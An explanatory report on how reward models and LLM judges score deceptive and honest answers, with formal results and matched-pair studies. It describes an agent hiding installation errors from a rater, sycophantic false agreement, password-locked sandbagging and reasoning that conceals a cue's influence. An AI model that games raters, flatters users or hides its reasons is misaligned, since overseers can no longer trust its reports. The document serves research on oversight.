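# How reward models and LLM judges score deceptive and honest answers

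## What reward models and LLM judges measure, and what counts as deceptive

Reward models and large language model (LLM) judges score answers written by language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A reward model, which some researchers call a preference model, is a language model trained on comparisons between answers to give any answer a numerical score. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions to score, compare or classify answers. Developers use both in place of people, whose ratings are slow and expensive to collect. In this report, "rater" means a reward model, an LLM judge or a person. Developers use raters to test which model answers better and to train models towards answers that score highly.

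An answer can score highly and still deceive its reader. How often this happens depends on what the score measures, which for a reward model depends on the pairs of answers it was trained on.

### From pairs of answers to a number

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method, which starts with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. Developers collect two answers to the same prompt, and a labeler picks the better one. They then take a language model, add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, and train the whole model to give chosen answers higher numbers than rejected ones. The finished reward model scores new answers from the policy, which is the model under training, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well.

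A formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the numbers to the choices. If rA and rB are the rewards of answers A and B, the chance that a labeler prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

where exp(r) means 2.718 to the power r. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, ran the formula in reverse to simulate labelers who miss some lies. They gave a truthful answer the reward 1. A deceptive answer got 2 if it slipped past a lie detector (a classifier that reads a model's internal activations and flags answers as deceptive) and −1 if the detector caught it. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, the simulated labeler picks the undetected lie over the truth with a chance of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. For the flagged lie exp(−1) is 0.37, and the chance drops to 0.37 / (0.37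 + 2.72), or 12%.

Adding 10 to all three rewards multiplies every term in the formula by the same factor, which cancels, so the chances are still 73% and 12%. Only the difference rA − rB matters. The same is true in training, which minimises the negative logarithm of the chance that the formula gives to the labeler's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the reward model puts the chosen answer 1 point ahead and 1.31 if it puts it 1 point behind, wherever the two answers sit on the scale. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the data constrain only differences within a prompt. A reward of 3 for an answer about tax and 1 for an answer about cooking therefore does not show that the tax answer is better, and no value on the scale means "honest". Hollinsworth and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the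 average reward towards zero, but this is only a convention about where zero lies. The meaningful quantity is the score gap, which is the honest answer's score minus the deceptive answer's score for the same prompt.

The labels in this procedure record which answer somebody picked, not whether it was true, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even in a wrong answer. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that predictors reading only the surface form of two answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of chat questions. The voters may still have considered substance, since good answers may well be better laid out too. But a reward model could fit about two thirds of those votes without checking a single claim. What the score measures depends on the labels. As Lambert notes, developers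 can also pair correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and train with the same formula, and the score then tracks correctness.

### A judge with a written instruction

An LLM judge doesn't need to be trained on comparisons. It is prompted with an instruction, the user's question and one or more answers, and it writes a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the method. The paper's instruction for comparing two answers lists accuracy as one of six criteria, along with helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail, and gives no weights.

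Other instructions separate these criteria. *TrustJudge* (2025) scores helpfulness on relevance, insight, practical use and clarity, without mentioning truth, and scores factuality separately on errors and misleading statements. A fluent lie may therefore correctly score high on helpfulness. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses a 1-to-5 scale for how truthful and non-misleading an answer is, and explicitly tells the judge not to reward confident falsehoods or mark down correct answers for caution. Judges of harm use another standard, which does not penalize a false but harmless answer. One judge can thus give the same deceptive reply four different scores, each correct for its instruction.

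Telling a judge to grade honesty does not guarantee that it will. Chen and colleagues hold that a valid judge must change its verdict when an edit changes the property being judged, and keep its verdict when an edit leaves that property alone. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a different paper from the similarly titled study by Zheng and colleagues, tested something close to the first requirement on medical conversations. The researchers kept the conversation and answer fixed but reversed the meaning of the criterion, so every verdict should have flipped. The verdict flipped in 16.8% of pairs for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by LLaMA. Mistral-7B wrote the reversed criteria, and although the researchers checked the paired criteria by hand, some faulty reversals may have lowered these figures. Reliability also varies with the criterion, which matters for deception because it is often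 nuanced. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) concludes that judges are better suited to clear, surface-level safety signals than to nuanced or context-dependent behaviour.

### One answer at a time, or two together

A rater can score one answer at a time (single scoring), or compare two answers and either pick the better one or declare a tie (side-by-side scoring). Bradley-Terry reward models are trained on pairs of answers but always use single scoring, with only the prompt and one answer as input. LLM judges can use either method, and the choice affects the result.

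An LLM judge's verdict on two answers depends partly on the order in which it sees them. Zheng and colleagues showed judges two very similar answers, then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. These models date from 2023 and the answers were deliberately similar, so the figures represent a bad case. The remedy is to run both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins both times.

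A second weakness is that judges can be swayed by an answer's style, especially when they compare two answers side by side. This bears more directly on deception, because a confident falsehood differs in style from a hedged honest answer. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well and rewrote one of each pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. They asked four open-weight judges to assess only the formatting. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them side by side. The researchers then took pairs of ordinary chat answers, applied the same rewrites to whichever answer a judge had ranked lower, and asked again. The preference flipped in about 35% of pairs compared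 side by side and 9% of pairs scored separately.

Scoring answers one at a time also has drawbacks. Zheng and colleagues note that it may miss subtle differences between two answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites work in which judges scoring this way were more easily fooled by answers designed to fool them, while side-by-side verdicts agreed more closely with human judgments. If an honest and a deceptive answer both get 6 out of 7, the judge may have missed the deception, or noticed it without lowering the score, or the scale may be too coarse to show a small deduction.

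The win rate, the share of pairs in which a named answer scores higher, also depends on how ties are counted. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, 80 are ties, the honest answer wins 15 and the deceptive answer wins 5. The honest win rate is 15% over all pairs, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 75% if ties are excluded.

In any format, the rater may be unable to check an answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten math questions, each with two answers shown in both orders, and counted how often it judged a wrong answer correct. It did so in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, 6 when told to reason step by step, and 3 when given a reference solution. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it.

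### Deceptive answers and mistaken answers

An answer is deceptive if it gives a false impression, whether by a false statement, an omission or a slanted selection of facts, and the model had the information to avoid doing so. A false answer is a mistake if the model lacked the information to answer correctly.

Suppose a letting agency runs a chat assistant. The system prompt, which is the operator's standing instruction and invisible to the customer, contains these facts about a flat: the boiler broke down twice last winter, the landlord has not replaced it, an engineer serviced it in September, and every room has a radiator. A customer asks, "Is the heating reliable?" Three possible replies:

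- Honest: "It broke down twice last winter. An engineer serviced it in September, but it is the same boiler."
- False: "Yes, the heating has never given any trouble."
- True but misleading: "An engineer serviced the boiler in September, and there is a radiator in every room."

| Reply | Rater sees question and reply only | Rater also sees the facts, and looks for false statements | Rater also sees the facts, and looks for false impressions |
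|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Plausible | Pass | Pass |
| False | Plausible | Fail | Fail |
| True but misleading | Plausible, if a little evasive | Pass | Fail |

A rater that sees only the question and the reply has no basis for failing any of the three replies. It may even score the honest reply lower because it contains bad news. Comparing the replies side by side reveals that the honest and false ones contradict each other, but not which one is wrong. A rater that has the facts can identify the false reply. It can identify the misleading reply only if its instructions cover omissions, because everything that reply states is accurate.

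If the system prompt did not mention the breakdowns, the same false reply would be a mistake, or at worst a careless guess. A rater with the landlord's repair log could see that the reply is false, but could not tell whether it is deceptive without knowing what the assistant had been told. This is why the fact goes in the prompt. DolusChat, the dataset that Hollinsworth and colleagues used, does this in 65,000 examples. Each has a system prompt containing sensitive and harmless facts, a user's question, and a matched pair of replies, one truthful and one deceptive.

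Facts that a model learned in training need a different check. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 multiple-choice questions in a neutral form and again with a hint that the user meant harm. It kept the questions that the model answered correctly in the neutral form and wrongly after the hint. This pattern is good evidence that the model had the right answer available.

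Wang and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, even if it does not intend to mislead or was only confused at that moment. Under this definition, a wrong answer that the user asked for is a lie, but the misleading boiler reply is not, because it contains no false statement. Detection rates for lies therefore cover a different set of answers from detection rates for deception as defined above.

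### Where the deceptive text comes from

The most direct way to get many deceptive answers for experiments is to instruct a model to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues prompted models for a truthful and a deceptive reply to each DolusChat question, had an LLM judge verify them, and obtained a usable pair for about 90% of prompts. It is still unclear whether instructed deception resembles spontaneous deception. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, studied both kinds in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and found, for each, the direction in the model's internal activations that separates deceptive from honest replies. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical and chance gives 0.011. This partial overlap was measured in only one model, and it concerns activations, which a rater reading the text doesn't see.

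A prompt can instead give the model a motive to deceive without telling it to, for example by describing a scenario in which candour would lose the operator a sale. This is closer to deployment, but the experimenter must decide afterwards which replies were deceptive, usually with another LLM judge, whose labels can be disputed. Luikham's judge sometimes marked a reply as an omission only because it left out a detail the user did not need.

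Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, produces models that deceive reliably. Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to give a weaker model's answers to mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. This training makes it hard to be sure that the model still internally represents the right answer when the password is absent. In simulated follow-up turns, the model admitted that 77% of its wrong solutions were wrong, but it also said that 40% of its correct solutions contained errors.

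Experimenters can also search ordinary output for deception. This method gives the most natural text but makes deception hardest to distinguish from error. When Wang and colleagues ran their lie detectors on Claude's replies to everyday requests, most of the detectors flagged around 5% of the replies, and some of the flagged replies contained plain inaccuracies.

### Noticing, scoring and training

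The evidence on whether a rater notices deception is the verdict a judge gives when an experimenter asks it about honesty or falsehood.

An answer's score may not show whether the judge or rater noticed the deception. A judge grading helpfulness may point out a false claim in its explanation and still rank the answer first for its detail. A rater may also mark down the evasive boiler reply for not answering the question, without knowing about the breakdowns.

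Hollinsworth and colleagues treat the score gap between deceptive and honest answers as deciding which way training moves the policy. On their account, it moves towards deception if undetected deceptive answers score higher than honest ones. But a gap measured on ready-made pairs covers only the answers in those pairs, and a policy produces new answers during training. Finding out whether the policy becomes more deceptive therefore takes a training run.

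## Formal results on raters who cannot see what the model hides

A rater that sees only a question and a reply cannot tell that a claim about a boiler is false. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what happens when a policy trains on scores from such a rater. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training with a reward model. In their setting, the policy sees everything that happens, while the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the outcome it believes occurred.

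### From belief to score

Let s be the full history of one attempt at a task and G(s) its true value to the rater. The rater sees only an observation O(s), and different histories can produce the same observation. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that the rater then gives to history s′. The score averages the true value over all the histories the rater considers possible:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

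The rater compares two attempts by these scores, with random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Given unlimited comparisons, the reward model recovers G_obs up to an added constant. Training then favours the policy with the highest J_obs, Lang and colleagues' term for the average G_obs. The rater actually wants a high J, the average true value.

### A hidden installation error

In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads the log. The agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now either stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running computations on its graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can add a suffix that discards the command's error messages, so that a failed attempt does not show in the log. A hidden failure is worse for the rater and subtracts a further penalty r, set here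 at 1 point.

A log that mentions only the driver is therefore ambiguous: either the agent never tried to install CUDA, or it tried, failed and hid the error. If h is the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure, the log scores

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5) = 1 − 6h

| What happened after the driver | What the log shows | True value | Score at h = 50% | Score at h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
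| CUDA installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Driver success, CUDA error | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver success only | −5 | −2 | −4.4 |
| CUDA not attempted | Driver success only | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |

Hiding the error scores higher than reporting it when 1 − 6h is greater than −4, or when the rater's suspicion h is below 5/6 (about 83%). At h = 50%, the hidden failure scores 2 points more than the reported one, although its true value is 1 point lower. If a rater values a hidden failure r points below a reported one, the threshold is 5 / (5 + r), so with r = 5 hiding stops scoring higher once suspicion reaches 50%.

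The agent must choose its command before it knows whether the installation will work. If success and failure are equally likely, trying openly is worth 3.5 points on average, trying with errors suppressed is worth 3, and stopping is worth 1. At h = 50%, the rater gives these choices average scores of 3.5, 4.5 and −2, so training selects trying with errors suppressed.

Lang and colleagues also simulated the example. They fitted rewards to the choices of a simulated rater, computed the best policy for those rewards, and repeated this for different values of h and r. The policy switched from suppressing errors to logging them exactly at the formula's threshold. This confirms the algebra, but the simulation has seven states and no language model.

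### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error E+ is the amount by which the rater's score exceeds the true value, and the underestimation error E− is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero when the error is in the other direction. At h = 50%, the hidden failure has an E+ of 3, and the agent that stopped has an E− of 3. For a policy π, E+(π) and E−(π) are the averages of these errors over everything the policy does.

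Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy π with π_true, the best policy by true value:

- **Deceptive inflation:** E+(π) > E+(π_true) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_true). The rater overestimates the policy by more, and the policy scores higher.
- **Overjustification:** E−(π) < E−(π_true) and J(π) < J(π_true). The rater underestimates the policy by less, but the policy does worse work.

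Suppressing errors at h = 50% is deceptive inflation. It raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5 and the average score from 3.5 to 4.5.

Overjustification appears if CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing and the rater sees a 90% chance of a hidden failure whenever the log shows nothing about CUDA. The agent should now stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the rater scores stopping at −4.4. Trying openly scores −2.5, which is also its true value, and trying with errors suppressed scores −2.86. The trained agent therefore tries openly, which gives the rater an accurate log but an outcome worth, on average, 3.5 points less than stopping.

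Neither definition mentions intent. Emmons, a co-author, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the team deliberately left out the policy's internal reasoning. If a policy learns by trial and error to do something that misleads the rater and raises its score, that behavior counts whether or not the policy models the rater's beliefs. The policy does have the information to avoid the false impression, since the paper's formal setup gives it a full view of events.

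The theorem assumes that a given history always produces the same observation. If a policy π_obs maximises J_obs but not J, and a policy π_true maximises J but not J_obs, then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π_true.

The proof is short. For any history, E+ − E− equals G_obs − G, because one of the two errors is always zero and the other is the size of the difference. Averaging over a policy gives

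E+(π) − E−(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Going from π_true to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J grows. E+ − E− equals this difference, so it must grow too, which requires a larger E+, a smaller E−, or both. A larger E+ together with the higher J_obs meets one of the two definitions, and a smaller E− together with the lower J meets the other.

The theorem applies to a policy that is optimal for the rater's scores. It assumes unlimited comparisons by a rater whose values never change and whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It does not establish how often present raters fail, how far a policy moves towards deception in a training run of ordinary length, or which of the two failures will occur and how large it will be. But Lang and colleagues consider their rater an optimistic model of a person, and expect practical problems to be at least as bad.

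### What the rater can penalise

If two histories produce the same observation, the rater gives them the same score, so it cannot penalise an answer for being a lie. It can only penalise something visible, such as a missing log line or an implausibly absolute claim, and honest answers with the same feature receive the same penalty. In the CUDA example at h = 90%, the rater gives the hidden failure −4.4, which is 0.4 points below the reported failure, but it also gives −4.4 to an agent that stopped and hid nothing.

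A positive score gap is therefore weak evidence that a rater has detected a lie. To separate detection from general distrust, an experimenter could show the rater the same text in a case where it is true and the rater can verify it. If the score stays the same, the rater was responding to the wording.

Changing how the rater chooses does not solve the problem in general. Lang and colleagues give an example in which the best action and a worse one usually look identical, but the best one occasionally leads to a different, recognisable outcome. If the rater favours the shared appearance, training selects the worse action, which always produces it. If the rater favours the other outcome, training selects a third action that leads directly to it. No set of preferences between the two appearances makes training favour the best action over both others.

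A policy can also mislead the rater without suppressing anything. In the paper's other installation example, the default log records errors but not successes, so the absence of a NumPy error may mean that the agent installed the package or that it never tried. When installation succeeds half the time and the rater takes off 1 point for a longer log, the result depends on how the rater interprets the missing error. If the rater thinks there is more than a 30% chance that it means success, training selects an agent that skips the installation and leaves a log with no false entries. Below 30%, training selects the longer log, even though the rater prefers a shorter one.

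### Suspicion, fuller records and spot checks

A rater could correct for what the policy hides by taking the policy's incentives into account. If the rater knows the exact policy and how the environment behaves, and updates its beliefs perfectly, J_obs equals J for every policy. Such a rater would score a driver-only log −5 if the agent always suppresses errors, because the log would then mean a certain failure, and 1 if the agent always stops after the driver. A reward model that takes only the log as input cannot give it both scores. Filan also points out that people rate answers before training is finished, so they cannot know the policy it will produce.

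Emmons and his co-authors considered having the rater choose its level of suspicion, h, to steer the policy. With an even chance of success, any h above 83% correctly makes the agent log its errors. But if the chance of success is below one in three, no level of suspicion works. The agent should stop after the driver, yet training selects a hidden attempt when h is below 83% and an open one when it is above. Emmons accepts Filan's description of overjustification as a tax on caution, but he also finds something hopeful in it, because the same training pressure pushes the policy to tell the rater about work it has done well.

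Showing the rater more of the record is a more direct remedy. If the log included every command, the rater would see the suffix that discards errors and could tell apart the two histories behind the driver-only log. But the extra information has to distinguish between such histories, and more detail about the driver installation would not change h.

Spot checks can help even when the rater cannot see everything. Suppose the rater investigates a random share c of driver-only logs and finds out what happened. At h = 50%, a hidden failure scores −2 − 3c on average. This is below the −4 for a reported failure once c exceeds two thirds. An agent that honestly stopped scores −2 + 3c on average, which is 0 when c is two thirds. Suspicion alone would have lowered both scores to −4. This calculation assumes that training maximises the average score and that checks are never wrong. Two thirds is a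 lot of logs to check, though a larger penalty for hidden failures would reduce the share needed.

Asking the policy what happened takes fewer resources, but the rater must then be able to trust or verify the reply. Lang and colleagues compare this difficulty to the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. Their formal model does not cover a policy that reports directly on its own work, such as an asset manager that assures clients their investments are growing when they are not.

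### Correcting the scores afterwards

Lang and colleagues argue that the developer can sometimes correct this failure by knowing what the rater believes after each observation. The developer can then fit the reward model to true values that, averaged over the rater's beliefs, would produce the rater's choices, rather than treat each score as the value of what really happened.

More than one set of values may fit the rater's choices. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log with or without error suppression. If the rater considers the two equally likely, its choices determine only their average value, 11. Values of 31 for success with suppression and −9 for success without it fit every choice equally well, and a policy trained on them would suppress errors. The paper defines the ambiguity as ker B ∩ im Γ, the set of changes to the values that leave every belief-weighted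 average the same (ker B) and that can also arise by adding up rewards for individual states (im Γ). In the NumPy example the ambiguity is zero, because the other histories determine the missing values.

The researchers tried this correction in four settings of the two examples. The corrected version found the best action in three of them, and ordinary RLHF in none. The correction failed in the CUDA example with an even chance of success and h = 50%, where the agent still suppressed errors. The theory predicted leftover ambiguity there and in one of the three successes, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. They also prove that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values when there is no ambiguity. When there is, some of the values that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does. They advise caution in using RLHF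 when raters see only part of what happened, and recommend letting raters see all of it if possible.

Writing down a person's belief about every possible history is unrealistic, as the paper acknowledges. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces histories with features, such as "the robot grasped the ball". A history's true value is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the rater cares about it. The rater's score uses the same weights but counts the features the rater believes are present. In an early RLHF experiment, raters watching a video thought a robot hand was holding a ball when it was only in front of it, so they approved. A developer who knew of this mistake could attribute the approval to grasping and train the robot to grasp.

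This version also covers a rater who sees everything but cannot judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof that is beyond them. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough across observations to separate every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré show that the developer can use a substitute for the rater's exact set of features if it can express every value function and every pattern of feedback that the true set allows, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building the substitute from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but this proposal is preliminary and they do not test it. The correction also requires a way to determine which features are actually present in the policy's behaviour, so something other than the rater has to detect a hidden error.

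## Matched-pair experiments in which the rater scores general quality

In theory, a rater that sees only part of what happened can score a deceptive outcome above an honest one. To find out how often real raters do this, researchers give a rater an honest and a misleading answer to the same prompt and compare the scores. In the simplest design, the rater scores general quality without being told to look for deception. Most such experiments concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false.

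### False agreement and two kinds of correction

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran an early version at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. About half came from TruthfulQA, a test of popular falsehoods, and from a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers compared three kinds of reply:

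- Plain correction: a short sentence by a person, such as "I don't think that's right."
- Detailed correction: a paragraph by a language model explaining why the belief is wrong.
- False agreement: a paragraph by the same model arguing that the belief is true.

To get paragraphs that agreed with a misconception, the researchers told the model to deceive people subtly. They drew 4,096 paragraphs for each misconception and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the detailed corrections, so the false paragraphs had an advantage in polish.

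The rater was a different preference model, the one Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored the false agreement above the plain correction 95% of the time. The detailed correction usually scored higher than the false agreement, but in the hardest of eight difficulty groups the false agreement still scored higher 45% of the time.

False agreement beat the plain correction on 95% of the misconceptions partly because the correction offers so little. "I don't think that's right" gives the user no information about knuckles, and a rater of helpfulness can reasonably prefer a full paragraph. The rater's ignorance explains less of the result. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions a probability below 1% when asked directly whether each was true. Even if the plain correction won only on misconceptions in this group, false agreement still won on about 71% of all the misconceptions despite Claude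 2 firmly rejecting them. The preference model is not Claude 2, so this is only indirect evidence that the rater had the knowledge and did not use it.

The 45% may have more to do with ignorance. Sharma and colleagues measured a misconception's difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave to it being true, so the hardest group contains the claims that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. There are only 33 of them, and some are debatable, such as the claim that processed food has made human diets worse. The researchers acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true.

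In a similar comparison, five crowd workers judged each pair of replies, one agreeing with a misconception and the other correcting it in detail, for 1,330 judgments in all. They saw the prompt and both replies and chose the better one without looking anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as difficulty rose. Some of the false replies were convincing, and a wish to hear their own opinion confirmed explains little of why workers chose them, because the workers had not stated the misconception themselves, although some may have happened to share it.

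### Choosing the best of many answers

In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This shows, without any training, which answers a rater's scores favour. Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 answers per misconception from a model instructed to deceive, some of which corrected the user anyway, and used the Claude 2 preference model to select among them. Selection made truthful answers more common, but only slightly on the hardest misconceptions, where about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic. With a perfect rater, which picks a truthful answer whenever there is one, about 25% would have been sycophantic.

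On roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the preference model scored a false answer higher than an available truthful one. This is a severe test, because a few truthful answers may have been ranked against thousands of deceptive ones. When the requests were ordinary and the model writing the answers had not been told to deceive, selecting the highest-scoring of 32 answers reduced two forms of sycophancy: changing an answer to suit a user's suggestion, and repeating a user's wrong attribution of a poem.

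The researchers also kept the preference model the same but changed the prompt, adding an opening exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. Best-of-N sampling then produced truthful answers more often. One explanation is that the preference model could already distinguish some truthful answers from false ones, but this had little effect on its ordinary scores. However, the users in the misconception prompts are always wrong, so the opening may instead have raised the score of any answer that contradicts the user.

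### Released reward models

The Claude 2 preference model dates from 2023 and comes from one company. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested publicly available reward models on factual questions from TruthfulQA and other datasets, with added pressure from the user. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In another, the user challenges the assistant's first answer and asks, "Are you sure?"

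For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and guesses that it can. An agreeing answer says that the body gradually converts muscle into fat, while a correcting answer says that this is impossible. The reward models scored each answer, and the researchers compared the average scores of the two sets for each prompt.

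Corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but answers that agreed with the falsehood had the higher average on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?", and it was similar across question sets and types of reward model. These percentages do not measure the size of the gaps, since a prompt counts the same whether the averages differ slightly or by several points.

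The two sets of answers differ in more than truth. The instruction to support the user forbids the model from acknowledging that the user could be wrong, whereas the instruction to be accurate tells it to recheck carefully after a challenge. Answers that agree with the user may therefore sound more certain, and this tone could explain part of their advantage. A model trying to be accurate can also get a trivia question wrong.

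Shapira and colleagues then tested whether these averages predict the effect of best-of-N sampling. They split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average score, and applied the sampling to answers from an ordinary chat model. Larger values of N produced more agreement with the user's mistake on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less where correction had. The averages came from a different model's answers, so the result did not depend on reusing the same texts.

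An average can still mislead when selection is strong, because the few highest-scoring answers then matter most. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, shown here with illustrative numbers. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and all score 1. The other half correct the user, and nine in ten of them score 0 while the tenth is excellent and scores 5. Agreement then averages 1 and correction averages 0.5. The higher-scoring of two answers agrees with the user 70% of the time, up from 50% without selection. The highest-scoring of 64 agrees only 4% of the time, because 64 draws almost always include an excellent correction.

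The mix of answers a model produces matters too. If the model never agrees with a particular false belief, a reward model that favours agreement has no agreeing answer to select, however much higher it would score one.

### Where a preference for agreement could come from

Reward models learn from people's choices, so they may pick up a preference for agreement from the labels. Sharma and colleagues looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the choice. Agreement was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen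 by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates valid claims from invalid ones in HH-RLHF and two other datasets. An LLM judge rated how far each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

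| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

With ties excluded, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In HH-RLHF, much of this preference is harmless, because it was stronger when the user had a fact right than when the user held an invalid moral view. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between two chatbots' answers, the preference was strongest on invalid moral claims. The last two columns differ in subject as well as validity, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the user being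 wrong.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also infer that a reward model could learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with users who are wrong, even when most of the agreement in a dataset is appropriate. They did not train a reward model on the datasets to test this.

LLM judges can get a preference for agreement from their instructions instead. The same researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." A judge that follows these instructions should score a false agreement above a correction. The example shows that ordinary-sounding criteria can have this effect, but not how often they do, because the researchers had searched 3,602 values for those most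 likely to favour sycophancy.

### Admitting or hiding the reason for an answer

An honest and a deceptive reply can also reach the same conclusion and differ only in the reasons they give. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, built such pairs from unfaithful explanations, which leave out what changed the model's answer. The replies came from DeepSeek-R1, a Gemini 2.0 model and a Qwen model, all of which write out long reasoning before answering.

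The researchers asked multiple-choice exam questions, then asked them again with a cue that pointed to a different option. They compared ratings for replies to four cues:

- Professor: the prompt says that a Stanford professor chose the option.
- Black square: worked examples mark each correct option with a black square, and the real question has a square next to the cued option.
- Argument: the prompt contains a long argument for the option.
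- Wrong example: the prompt includes the same question with the cued option marked as correct, and warns that some labels may be wrong.

Depending on the model and the cue, 8% to 22% of answers switched to the cued option. A neutral phrase in place of the cue changed only 1% to 4% of answers, so the cue caused most of the switches.

For each switched question, the researchers drew ten more replies, and an LLM judge sorted them by whether they admitted the cue's influence. Each pair has one reply that admits it and one that does not, both with the same final answer. In the paper's example, the question is which culture built temple mounds. The honest reply says that Mississippian seems the best fit but that the model should respect the professor's choice of Hohokam, and it answers Hohokam. The concealing reply gives the same answer on the grounds that the Hohokam are associated with temple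 mounds, and it does not mention the professor.

Chua and Evans could not access the reward models that companies had used in training, so they asked GPT-4o to rate each reply separately from 0 to 10, with higher ratings for replies that followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, the concealing reply won 63% of the time for Gemini and 71% for Qwen. The researchers also tried a rule that always picks the shorter reply. The table shows the percentage of the time the concealing reply won under each cue, with the paper's margins of error.

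| Replies by | Winner chosen by | Professor | Black square | Argument | Wrong example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | GPT-4o's rating | 81 ± 17 | 86 ± 19 | 65 ± 20 | 78 ± 15 |
| Gemini | Shorter length | 77 ± 18 | 67 ± 33 | 73 ± 19 | 57 ± 22 |
| Qwen | GPT-4o's rating | 84 ± 10 | 95 ± 9 | 85 ± 12 | 100 ± 0 |
| Qwen | Shorter length | 74 ± 12 | 100 ± 0 | 83 ± 13 | 100 ± 0 |
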